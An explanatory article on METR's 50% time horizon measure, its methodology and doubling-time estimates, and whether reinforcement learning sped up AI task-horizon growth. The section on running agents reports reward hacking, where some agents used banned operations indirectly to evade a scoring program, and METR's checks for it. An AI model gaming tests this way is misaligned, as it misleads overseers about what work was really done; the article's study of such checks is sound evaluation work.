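# Did AI Task Horizons Start Growing Faster, and Was Reinforcement Learning the Cause?

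## The claim, and how METR measures a time horizon

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, partly to learn whether they are becoming dangerous. Its best-known measure is the 50% time horizon. METR gives a large set of software tasks to an AI agent, which is a language model that has tools and works through a task step by step. It also times skilled people on the same tasks. The horizon is the human completion time at which METR's statistical model predicts that the agent will succeed half the time. An agent with a one-hour horizon has about an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person an hour, with better odds on shorter tasks and worse odds on longer ones.

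Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure and plotted it against the release dates of the leading models. The horizon doubled roughly every seven months, from about 2 seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 to about 110 minutes for its o3 in April 2025. The paper added that the trend might have sped up since 2024, and METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) described it as "possibly accelerating to every 4 months in 2024". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, gives four months as the rate in the original plot, omitting both the "possibly" and the seven-month figure.

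The usual claim is that time horizons went from doubling about every seven months to about every four, and that reinforcement learning is the reason. The faster growth began at about the time when developers started to release reasoning models, which they train with large amounts of reinforcement learning. Kwa and colleagues made a cautious version of this claim, writing that growth since 2024 "could be explained by" training that makes models better at carrying a task through many steps. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, more or less takes the explanation for granted, and cites the speed-up from reinforcement learning as a case of progress that came without a matching increase in research effort. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen reasonable arguments that much larger reinforcement learning runs would bring an eight-hour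 horizon by August 2025, but by then he judged that progress had been only somewhat faster than before, with no very large jump.

The cause of any speed-up matters because it determines what to watch. If pretraining, the broad first stage of training, sets the pace of progress, the trend depends on how fast developers can enlarge their pretraining runs. If reinforcement learning sets it, the trend depends on how much computation developers put into that stage and on the supply of suitable practice tasks. Gains from the two stages can also run out at different times. Kwa and colleagues considered the possibility that the training of 2024 and 2025 was a one-time boost from easy gains, after which growth would slow again, though on balance they expected such training to raise the growth rate. Going from a horizon of 39 minutes, their figure for OpenAI's o1, to a working month of 167 hours takes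 about eight doublings. That is 4.8 years at their assumed 218 days per doubling, but two years and eight months at four months per doubling. The growth rate therefore affects the forecast more than an error of a factor of two in the horizon itself, which moves the date by only about 0.6 years at the slower rate.

### How developers train and run the models

Training a large language model starts with pretraining, in which the developer runs an enormous amount of text through the model and repeatedly adjusts its internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. For years, developers improved models mainly by making them larger or training them on more text, which takes more computation. Kwa and colleagues estimate that the computation used to train the most impressive models has grown by a factor of at least 10,000 since GPT-2. After pretraining, a model has learned a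 great deal about programming but has had no practice in completing tasks.

Models practise through reinforcement learning (RL). A model attempts tasks, and training adjusts it towards the attempts that earned more reward. Developers have long used human ratings as a source of reward to make chatbots more helpful, but ratings are slow and expensive to collect. The RL at issue here relies on automatic checks, in which a program compares a model's answer to a maths problem with the known answer or runs its code against a set of tests. A computer can do this millions of times. Newsroom America reports that RL has driven gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

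Agentic RL extends the method to tasks of many steps. The model runs a command, reads the error message, edits a file and tries again, and it collects a reward at the end if the final result passes. Since only the result counts, researchers also speak of outcome-based RL, which is the term Kwa and colleagues use in their suggested explanation. It is easy to see why this kind of training in particular might lengthen horizons. When they read through 31 failed runs by a GPT-4 model from late 2023, 12 of the failures came from repeating an action that had already failed. Among 32 failed runs by o1 there were 2 such cases. (The o1 failures came from harder tasks, so the two samples are not strictly comparable.)

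Developers use RL to train reasoning models to write out long reasoning before they answer or act. OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, was the first that many people could use, and o1 and o3 followed. Writing out this reasoning adds to inference compute, the computation used to run a model rather than train it. Users can also increase inference compute by letting a model reason for longer, or by letting it make several attempts and keeping the best. A reasoning model therefore usually has more RL training than an older model and also uses more computation per task, which makes it harder to tell whether RL caused any faster growth in time horizons.

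The last part of the method is the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and runs it in a loop as an agent. METR's basic scaffold in 2025 let the model issue one Python or Bash command at a time, returned the output, and repeated until the model submitted an answer or hit a limit. For o1, METR used a more elaborate scaffold in which the model wrote a plan, proposed three commands that followed the plan and three that ignored it, and scored all six twice. The scaffold then ran the command with the best average score. METR made the switch because o1 and o1-preview "seemed to struggle with tool use" and with acting as agents generally. This was reasonable because METR wanted to find out what each model could do, but it means the first reasoning models on the plot ran on different software from the models just before them.

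### The tasks

METR's tasks come from three sources. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) covers software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. In a short HCAST task, the agent must look up a simple fact on Wikipedia, which takes a person about a minute. In a long one, it must make a Python program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster by writing custom code for a graphics processor, which takes a person about eight hours. RE-Bench consists of open-ended research engineering problems in machine learning, all of which METR rates at eight hours. In one, the agent is given a small language model with part of it scrambled and must restore as much of the model's performance as it can.

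The SWAA set (software atomic actions) contains the shortest tasks, which are single steps that take people 1 to 30 seconds. A typical task is to pick the shell script from a list of four file names, which takes about 3 seconds.

| Source | Tasks in TH1 (March 2025) | Tasks in TH1.1 (January 2026) | Human time per task in TH1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA | 66 | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds |
| HCAST | 97 | 157 | 1 minute to 30 hours |
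| RE-Bench | 7 | 5 | 8 hours |
| Total | 170 | 228 | |

TH1 and TH1.1 are METR's short names for the first two versions of its time horizon suite. Here, TH2 means the longer tasks of November 2026, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next large update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America describes the additions as tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and more open-ended ones.

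METR needed the SWAA questions, which are trivial for any recent model, to measure the early part of the trend. Without them, Kwa and colleagues had only HCAST and RE-Bench, on which GPT-3 scores zero, so the data began with GPT-4 in 2023 and covered about two years. Adding these very short tasks let them include GPT-2, which gets 40% right, and GPT-3, which gets 65%. The 2019 to 2022 part of the seven-month trend therefore depends almost entirely on questions that take people seconds. To limit bias, the task writers produced a first set of 71 questions without running any model on it, then dropped the ones that more than one human tester failed.

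Every task in TH1 comes with a program that scores the result. METR could hardly score the results by hand, since it runs many models on hundreds of tasks, with several attempts at each. But tasks that a program can score are also the ones on which developers can most easily do RL. If RL were responsible for a fast trend, we would expect to see the trend on these tasks, and it is weaker evidence about work that no program can grade.

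### Timing people

To give each task a length, METR pays people to do it and times them. For TH1 it used more than 800 timed attempts, called human baselines, totalling 2,529 hours. The people were professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. On HCAST they worked in the same computer environment as the agents while METR recorded their screens and audio, and they earned bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than others. METR's ordinary setup adds seconds or tens of seconds of overhead, which is too much to time a two-second question, so for SWAA METR's own staff answered in a purpose-built web page that stopped the clock when they chose an answer.

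METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times people took when they completed it successfully. If three people needed 30 minutes, one hour and four hours, the length is the cube root of the product of those times, or about 76 minutes. The ordinary average would be 110 minutes, and the slowest person's time would contribute most of it. Kwa and colleagues preferred the geometric mean because human times on a task are roughly symmetric on a logarithmic scale (a person is about as likely to take twice the median time as half of it), and because it predicted the agents' success better than the ordinary average did.

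Leaving out the failures is the more debatable choice. Of 558 human attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench, 286 succeeded. Kwa and colleagues gave two reasons for excluding the rest. Estimating how success rises with time for each task would take far too many attempts, and many people failed for reasons that do not apply to a model: they lacked the particular expertise, they got bored, or the pay scheme made it sensible to guess quickly and move on to an easier task. Excluding failures biases the task lengths downward, because the people who would have needed longest tend to be the ones who gave up. Kwa and colleagues thought this bias was worst on the long tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded.

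For RE-Bench, METR instead fixes the time at eight hours. An agent passes if it matches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

Some tasks have no usable human times, so METR's researchers estimate their length. In TH1, they did this for 21 HCAST tasks. Estimates are much more common among the longest tasks. METR (2026) reported in its announcement of TH1.1 that only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had real human times. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation, doubling times changed by less than 10%.

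### Running the agents

METR runs each agent several times on each task because the same agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. For the original paper, it ran each agent about eight times per task. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR keeps its current results, it now launches six runs per task, or roughly a thousand for each model. Before these runs, staff try the model on a small, separate set of development tasks, choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures. Each run has a limit on time and on how much text the model may produce, and METR checks afterwards that these limits did not hold the model back.

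METR also checks for reward hacking, which means getting the score without doing the work. For example, one RE-Bench task asks for a language model built without certain standard operations, and some agents used those operations indirectly, in a way the scoring program could not detect. METR searches the transcripts for keywords, has language models flag suspicious runs and looks at runs by hand. Several human reviewers then decide whether to change the score. This check matters more than usual in a study of RL, because RL rewards whatever passes the test. A model may well learn tricks along with skills, and without the review, part of any measured gain could come from better cheating.

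METR scores each run as a success or a failure. If a task has a graded score, METR sets a threshold, usually the target that the human testers also had to reach. It then weights the tasks, because many belong to families of similar tasks, such as making a 3×3 crossword and a 5×5 one, and an agent that can do one can probably do another. Each task in a family of n tasks gets a weight of 1/√n, so a family of 16 counts four times as much as a task that stands alone. The family would count 16 times as much without weighting, and the same as a single task with weights of 1/n.

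### From success rates to a horizon

METR now has, for each agent, a success rate on every task and a length for every task. What it wants is a single length. It could look for the tasks that the agent solves half the time, but there are few tasks at any given length and they differ a lot in difficulty. So it fits a curve through all of them, a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near 1 for very short tasks to near 0 for very long ones:

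p = 1 / (1 + exp(−b (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply p falls as t grows. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, whatever b is. Because the formula uses logarithms to base 2, the logarithm of the odds of success drops by b each time the task doubles in length.

Take an agent with a horizon of 60 minutes and b = 0.6. A task of 15 minutes is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so the exponent is −0.6 × 2 = −1.2, and p = 1 / (1 + e^−1.2), or about 77%. A task of four hours is two doublings longer, which gives about 23%. Over a wider range the predictions look like this:

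| Task length | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 97% |
| 4 minutes | 91% |
| 15 minutes | 77% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 4 hours | 23% |
| 16 hours | 8% |

An agent's success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. An agent with a one-hour horizon still sometimes fails a task that takes a person a few minutes, and occasionally completes one that takes a person two working days.

One can read the same curve at other levels of reliability. For the 80% horizon, the odds of success must be four to one, so b times the number of doublings below h must equal the natural logarithm of 4, which is about 1.39. With b = 0.6 that makes 2.31 doublings, and 60 minutes halved 2.31 times is about 12 minutes. This agrees with the real data, in which Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. They also found that the two grew at nearly the same rate, doubling in 204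 and 207 days, so for the long-run trend it makes little difference which one is used. (METR writes the formula with natural logarithms. Its slope parameter β equals b divided by 0.693, so that b = 0.6 corresponds to β of about 0.87, and the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).)

METR's method adapts item response theory, which psychologists use to estimate test-takers' ability and question difficulty together from right and wrong answers. METR uses the time a task takes humans as its difficulty and estimates only the agent's ability. Each model's horizon therefore doesn't depend on how other models did, and it is measured in minutes rather than as an abstract ability score. The method has to assume that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. This assumption does not quite hold, as Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that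 difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes.

To fit the curve, METR finds the h and b that make the observed successes and failures most probable, with each task counted according to its weight. This criterion heavily penalizes confident mistakes, which can have odd effects. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) tested this on Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model that then had the longest measured horizon, at about 12 hours. When METR changed the record so that the model succeeded in every run on tasks under 15 minutes, the 50% horizon fell to 9 hours, even though the new record was strictly better. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours. In the real data, the model had failed on a few very easy tasks, and the fit could accommodate those failures only by flattening the whole curve, which pushed its middle to the right. Without those failures, the curve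 can drop more steeply.

The same note addressed a mistake in METR's software, which until March 2026 had included a small penalty on steep curves. Such penalties are common, but this one did not belong in the fit. It tended to lower the 50% horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones, so correcting it cut recent horizons by up to 20% and changed early ones less. An error like this makes a trend look steeper, though 20% is small compared with the several doublings between these models. METR also tried other curves on Opus 4.6, and the reasonable ones gave 50% horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5. When it tested the curves on task families held out of the fit, a logistic curve with the same steepness for all models predicted best. There seems to be too little data to estimate a separate steepness for each model.

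### How certain a horizon is

METR calculates a 95% confidence interval for each horizon by resampling. It builds a new dataset by drawing task families at random from the real ones, with repeats allowed, then draws tasks within each family and runs within each task in the same way. Then it fits the curve again. After thousands of repetitions (Kwa and colleagues used 10,000), the middle 95% of the resulting horizons form the interval. METR resamples at all three levels because attempts at the same task resemble each other, and so do tasks in the same family. Treating a thousand runs as independent evidence would make the interval far too narrow.

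Even so, the intervals are wide. In TH1.1, the first GPT-4 has a horizon of 3.5 minutes, with an interval from 1.6 to 6.9, and Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, has a horizon of 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) quotes an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the next model in that line, Opus 4.6. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the central figure of 12 hours literally. The upper end is poorly constrained because an agent that solves most of the long tasks has few failures from which to estimate where its curve falls, and some of the resampled datasets contain hardly any.

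Kwa and colleagues had more confidence in the growth rate than in the horizon of any one model, because all the models attempt the same tasks and so share most of the error. If the suite happens to contain unusually easy four-hour tasks, every capable model looks better than it should, and the whole line moves up without changing its slope. But this only partly protects the growth rate, because the horizon of a 2023 model depends mostly on tasks of a few minutes, and that of a late 2025 model on tasks of several hours. A quirk in one part of the suite can therefore shift just one end of the line, which changes the slope.

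The resampling also treats the length of each task as known, so it leaves out the possibility that a task labeled ten hours would take a typical expert five. It does capture how the result depends on which tasks METR happened to include, which METR considers the largest source of uncertainty.

### What a horizon does not mean

A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by the hours of human labour they take. The most common misreading is that a model with a two-hour horizon can work on its own for two hours. METR (2026) put this first in a January list of misunderstandings, written by one of the original paper's main authors. An agent is typically several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes, because it often writes in one go what a person would build up by trial and error. An agent may also run all night on a problem without making progress, which adds nothing to its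 horizon. Combining small tasks does not make a longer one either. Under METR's definition, a thousand separate one-hour maths problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times.

The 50% success rate that defines a time horizon reflects a mixture of tasks a model can do and tasks it cannot, more than an even chance of success on each task. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a measured horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. When METR looked at the model's record on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it found that GPT-5 solved about a third of them every time, failed about a third every time, and had mixed results only on the rest. Running the agent again will not help with the tasks it fails every time.

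An eight-hour horizon does not mean that a model can do a given employee's work for a day, or even half of it. The people METR times start each task with little context, like a new hire or a freelancer, while most professionals already know the context of their work. Kwa and colleagues compared the two on a few real issues from METR's own code and found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The agents' success rates matched those predicted from the contractors' times and were lower than those predicted from the maintainers' times. Most jobs also involve other people and goals that no program can score, and METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks. Horizons may be quite different outside software, and METR expects them to span several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable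 tasks.

METR does not measure every model, so the highest point on the chart at a given date may not be the best model available then. In the spring of 2026, its list of recent releases without a horizon included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Such gaps matter for the doubling time, which is the time in which the frontier horizon doubles. It is estimated by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date. The line uses only frontier models, those whose horizon exceeded that of every earlier model, and there are few of them. Since May 2026, METR has also warned on its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the TH1.1 tasks.

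## Reported doubling times from March 2025 to November 2026

To fit the line that gives a doubling time, METR takes the base-2 logarithm of each horizon, so that every doubling adds exactly one. With h for the horizon in minutes and d for the release date in days, the line is

log₂ h = a + s·d

The slope s is the number of doublings per day, so the doubling time is 1/s. Least squares, the usual way to fit such a line, makes the total of the squared vertical distances between points and line as small as possible. Its slope is

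s = Σ (d − d̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ (d − d̄)²

where y stands for log₂ h, and d̄ and ȳ are averages over the models in the fit. The term d − d̄ determines how much each model matters. A model released close to the average date hardly tilts the line whatever its horizon, while one released long before or long after has a lot of leverage.

A straight line on this scale assumes exponential growth. METR compared exponential growth with linear growth, in which the horizon gains the same number of minutes every year, and hyperbolic growth, in which the horizon grows faster and faster until it becomes infinite at a definite date. For models released from early 2019 to March 2025, the exponential curve fitted much better than either alternative. METR also considered an S-shaped curve that levels off at a ceiling, but horizons have not yet slowed, and without a slowdown, tiny differences in the data greatly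 change the estimated ceiling. Most of the models behind the faster estimates came out after the period METR compared.

### A worked example

Seven models are enough to show the calculation. METR's announcement of TH1.1 gives their horizons on both of METR's first two task suites.

| Model | Release date | Days after GPT-4 | Horizon on TH1 (minutes) | Horizon on TH1.1 (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
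| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 0 | 5.4 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6 November 2023 | 237 | 8.5 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 426 | 9.2 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 713 | 56 | 60 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 764 | 94 | 121 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 877 | 138 | 214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 986 | 289 | 320 |

The crudest estimate uses only the first and last rows. On TH1.1 the horizon rose from 3.5 to 320 minutes, a factor of 91. That is 6.5 doublings in 986 days, or about 151 days per doubling. On TH1 it rose from 5.4 to 289 minutes, which is 5.7 doublings, or about 172 days each.

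A least-squares line through all seven models gives a doubling time of 131 days on TH1.1 and 165 days on TH1. METR's own fits to models released since 2023 include more models and give the same two figures, though agreement to the day is partly luck. The fitted line is steeper than the two-point estimate because GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, which were hardly better than GPT-4, lie well below a straight line from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5. Both came out before the average release date, so they pull down the left side of the fitted line.

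METR usually fits its trend line only to frontier models, because small and cheap models would lower the line in years when developers happened to release more of them. This rule can be arbitrary in close cases. On TH1, Claude Opus 4.1 had a horizon of 114 minutes, just above the 109 of xAI's Grok 4. It held the record for only two days, until GPT-5 came out, but it counts as much as any other point in the fit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a longer horizon, at 122 minutes, but is excluded because it came out a few weeks after GPT-5. The rule also favours models whose horizons METR happens to overestimate, since they are more likely to set a record.

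Uncertainty in the human times affected the horizons but hardly affected the doubling times that ErnestScribbler recalculated, because an error shared by all the models does not change the slope. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting the failed human attempts would raise them by 28 to 47%. If the oldest model's horizon rose by 28% and the newest model's by 47%, that would add only 0.2 doublings to the 6.5 between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5.

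An error that grows with task length would change the slope. ErnestScribbler suggested that METR may have introduced such an error by assigning stronger people to harder tasks, but the public data could not test this. Those people would have finished sooner than a typical professional, making the long tasks look shorter than they are. Recent models' estimated horizons would then be too low, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the reported one.

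### METR's estimates

The table below lists METR's doubling times. The last column converts each one to a yearly growth factor, 2^(365/d), where d is the doubling time in days.

| Models released since | Task suite | Doubling time (days) | Interval (days) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | TH1 | 196 | 162 to 223 | 3.6 times |
| 2019 | TH1.1, with TH1 horizons for models before 2023 | 196 | not given | 3.6 times |
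| 2023 | TH1 | 165 | 129 to 211 | 4.6 times |
| 2023 | TH1.1 | 131 | 107 to 161 | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | TH1 | 109 | not given | 10 times |
| 2024 | TH1.1 | 89 | not given | 17 times |

If a model has a one-hour horizon, its successor a year later would have a horizon of less than four hours at the long-run rate and about 17 hours at the fastest rate. Converting doubling times to yearly growth also magnifies the uncertainty. For models since 2023 on TH1.1, the interval of 107 to 161 days corresponds to yearly growth of 4.8 to 10.6 times.

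METR rounds 196 days to seven months, but it is closer to six and a half. The long-run figure was slightly longer earlier in 2025, and ryan_greenblatt put it at about 210 days that August. METR calls progress since 2023 "20% more rapid" on TH1.1 than on TH1 because the doubling time is 131 days on TH1.1, down from 165 on TH1. This drop means 26% more doublings per year.

METR calculates these intervals with the same resampling it uses for a single horizon, so they show how much the doubling time might change with a different set of tasks. They do not account for random variation in which models developers released and when. This omission matters most for the fits since 2024, which include the fewest models.

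### Why the new tasks changed the recent rates

METR built TH1.1 from TH1 by adding 73 HCAST tasks and removing 15. It also updated 53 of the tasks it kept, changing the definition of some and the human time estimate of others. Most changes and removals dealt with tasks that had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or an easy way to cheat. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR then remeasured 14 of the 33 models. It left out models that developers had withdrawn, that would have needed a heavily modified scaffold, or that were too far behind the frontier to affect the trend.

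In TH1.1, METR's estimated horizons fell for older models and rose for newer ones. GPT-4's fell by 35% and GPT-4 Turbo's by 57%, while o3's rose by 29%, GPT-5's by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%. Both changes make the trend since 2023 steeper, but the lower estimates for models from 2023 and early 2024 contributed more. In the seven-model example, updating only the three oldest models shortens the doubling time from 165 to 139 days, while updating only the four newest shortens it to 154.

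The fit since 2019 did not change, partly because METR did not remeasure GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which kept their TH1 horizons and have the most leverage. Lowering GPT-4's horizon makes a line that starts in 2023 steeper because GPT-4 is at its left end, but has very little effect on a line that starts in 2019, where GPT-4 is near the middle. GPT-4o is to the right of the middle, so its lower horizon offsets some of the increase for GPT-5. The longer line fit the points slightly less well than before, as one would expect if the series bends upward.

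METR also changed its evaluation software from Vivaria, its in-house system, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. It ran five models on the old tasks in both. Two did significantly better in Vivaria, perhaps because its scaffold suited them. GPT-4o's horizon was 9.2 minutes in Vivaria and 6.0 in Inspect, and o3's was 94 and 78. The other three models showed no significant difference. METR also compared three models on the new tasks and found almost no difference. GPT-4o's horizon was 6 minutes in Vivaria and 5 in Inspect, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 56 and 57, and o3's was 116 and 119. METR attributes most of the change in horizons to the tasks and to random variation between runs, and a small share to the software.

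METR's explanation is that the added tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, so TH1.1 measures a slightly different trend. It considers the new suite better overall. The TH1.1 figure of 131 days lies just inside the TH1 interval of 129 to 211, but METR points out that this is less reassuring than it looks. The interval describes how far the result might move with an entirely new set of tasks, whereas 155 of the 228 tasks in TH1.1 came from TH1. A change of 34 days from replacing a third of the suite suggests that the growth rate depends considerably on the choice of tasks.

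All these figures date from January 2026, before METR corrected the fitting error that had inflated some recent horizons by up to 20%. The correction would lengthen the doubling times slightly. If Opus 4.5's horizon fell by the full 20% and GPT-4's stayed the same, the two-point estimate on TH1.1 would rise from 151 to 159 days.

### How the start date changes the answer

Starting the fit in 2024 instead of 2023 shortens the doubling time by about a third on either suite, because it leaves out most of a period of slow growth. Between March 2023 and May 2024, the horizon on TH1.1 rose from 3.5 to 5 minutes, about half a doubling in 14 months. It then reached 60 minutes with Claude 3.7 Sonnet about nine months later, a rate of one doubling every 80 days.

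Growth looks slower again if the fit starts later still. With GPT-4o and everything after it, the example gives a doubling time of 113 days on TH1 and 90 on TH1.1, close to METR's 109 and 89. With only the four models of 2025, it gives 124 and 120. Four models are too few to be conclusive, but the two suites give similar doubling times for 2025, and both are longer than three months. The 89-day figure depends heavily on the jump between mid-2024 and early 2025, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. A straight-line fit cannot distinguish a jump followed by moderately fast growth from growth that was fast throughout.

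The fit since 2024 also depends heavily on one weak model, GPT-4o, which has by far the most leverage because it is alone at the early end of the date range. Using the 6-minute horizon that METR measured for it in Vivaria, instead of the 5 minutes measured in Inspect, changes the example's doubling time from 90 to 94 days.

How fast 2024 looks depends on the endpoints chosen. ryan_greenblatt estimated a doubling time of about 185 days for that year and 135 days for 2025 up to August, so by his account 2024 was only slightly faster than the long-run trend. Measuring from GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023, at 8.5 minutes on TH1, to o1 in December 2024, which Kwa and colleagues put at 39 minutes, gives nearly the same result as the 185-day estimate, with 2.2 doublings in 395 days, or 180 days each. Measuring from GPT-4o to Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the same suite gives 110 days. Much of the difference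 comes from the six months after GPT-4 Turbo, when the horizon barely changed.

METR's view of the recent trend has changed along with the data. The first version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) checked whether the long-run trend depended on the very short SWAA tasks by leaving them out and fitting only the models from 2023 to 2025. The resulting growth rate was within 11% of the long-run one. A later version found growth about 20% faster in the same check. The first version came out in March 2025, a month before o3, when the evidence of a faster trend since 2024 rested on only about six models. In January 2026, METR still described the growth it had measured over 2025 as consistent with the historical trend. That was a fair description on TH1, where the interval for models since 2023 includes 196 days, but the TH1.1 interval excludes that figure.

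Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, also found acceleration on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics.

### The first models of 2026

METR's January estimates end with Opus 4.5, so the 2026 models were a test of them. In the middle of that month, Cotra published a forecast of the frontier horizon at the end of the year. She reasoned that the long-run trend would take it from about five hours to somewhat less than 20. Because growth might have sped up, she raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than 40.

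Opus 4.6 came out in February with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, halfway to her median after little more than a month. Opus 4.5's horizon was 320 minutes, so this is 1.2 doublings in two and a half months, or a doubling time of about two months. But the interval for Opus 4.6 is wide enough to include anything from no growth since Opus 4.5 to more than three and a half doublings. Comparing two neighbouring models can't give a usable growth rate when one horizon is this uncertain, which is a good reason to fit a line through many models.

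METR kept adding models to its chart, including GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in April and an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May. TH1.1 had a 16-hour limit, so METR needed longer tasks to follow the trend much further.

### The November 2026 update

METR published results on longer tasks on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The length of tasks that frontier models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. METR gave an interval of 2.1 to 4.9 months in its posts about the update.

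The estimated doubling time is about 110 days, with an interval of 64 to 149 days, or tenfold growth per year. It lies between the two recent rates on TH1.1, 131 days since 2023 and 89 since 2024, and almost matches the rate since 2024 on TH1. The interval includes all three rates, so the update does little to distinguish between them, but it excludes the long-run rate of 196 days. Adding newer models did not move the estimate back towards seven months, contrary to what someone would have expected if they thought in January that the faster growth was an artefact of a few models from 2024 and 2025.

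The work-week figure of forty hours is 7.5 times Opus 4.5's horizon on TH1.1, or 2.9 doublings, and GPT-6 Astra came out less than a year after Opus 4.5. If horizons on the two suites were comparable, the doubling time between the two releases would be at most about four months. They may not be, because GPT-5's horizon changed considerably when METR replaced only part of TH1.

Faisal reports that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. This was already true of the longest tasks in TH1.1, but METR could base most of that trend on shorter tasks that people had completed. If METR's staff overestimated the length of week-long tasks by a factor of two, the newest horizons would be about twice as long as they should be. The error would be largest at the end of the trend line, where it affects the slope most. The title of the update by Kinniment and colleagues describes capabilities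 as both improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

Some of the new tasks also call for judgment. METR chose ones that bear on whether AI could automate AI research. In one, models design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers score them. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff did not consider any of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

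METR (2026) had used similar material in September, when it tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release. One of the five tasks drew on a dataset of conceptual arguments that people had rated. Another was a restricted version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible. A timer can score the speedrun automatically, but scoring the arguments requires human ratings.

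Models are improving at evaluation design. METR rated Opus 5.5's designs "borderline above the bar", whereas it had rated designs from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". No design was useful to METR, so the bar is evidently lower than that. These ratings cannot produce a doubling time, because they rank models without measuring the gaps between them and because there are few such tasks. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on this kind of work to remain hard to establish. The 3.6-month figure is therefore weak evidence of how quickly models are gaining judgment.

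## Statistical tests for a change in the trend

A shorter doubling time since 2023 could be noise rather than a change in the trend, because any stretch of a noisy series has a somewhat different slope from the whole, and METR's recent stretches contain few models. A proper test fits one straight line, two lines, and a gradually steepening curve to the same log horizons and compares how well each fits.

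If two lines fit best, it matters how they differ. In a level shift, the frontier jumps once and then grows at the old rate. In a slope change, the growth rate itself is different from then on. One equation covers both:

log₂ h = a + s·t + R·(j + c·t)

Here t is the time since the first reasoning model, and R is 1 for a reasoning model and 0 for any other. The jump, j, is measured in doublings, and c is the change in slope. After a jump of one doubling, models reach every later horizon one old doubling time sooner, whereas the time gained from a steeper slope grows with each further doubling.

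Kwa and colleagues (2025) had only seven frontier models from 2024 and 2025, too few to test for a change in the trend or to tell whether the faster growth was noise. They recommended a change-point analysis if it continued. They did find that o3 was further above the long-run line than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006). They also compared exponential, linear and hyperbolic growth, but each of those is a single smooth curve for the whole period, so the comparison does not test for a change partway through. They left out more flexible curves, such as a double exponential, because with 12 frontier models an extra parameter would probably fit noise. The exponential fit well, with an R² of at least 0.96, but a line that spans nearly 12 doublings can have a high R² even if the growth rate changed near the end.

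### The plateau after GPT-4

On METR's TH1.1 suite, the slowest stretch of growth since 2023 comes just before the fastest.

| From | To | Horizon (minutes) | Days | Doublings | Days per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | GPT-4o | 3.5 to 5 | 426 | 0.5 | about 830 |
| GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5 to 60 | 287 | 3.6 | 80 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60 to 320 | 273 | 2.4 | 113 |
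| GPT-4 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.5 to 320 | 986 | 6.5 | 151 |
| GPT-4o | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 to 320 | 560 | 6.0 | 93 |

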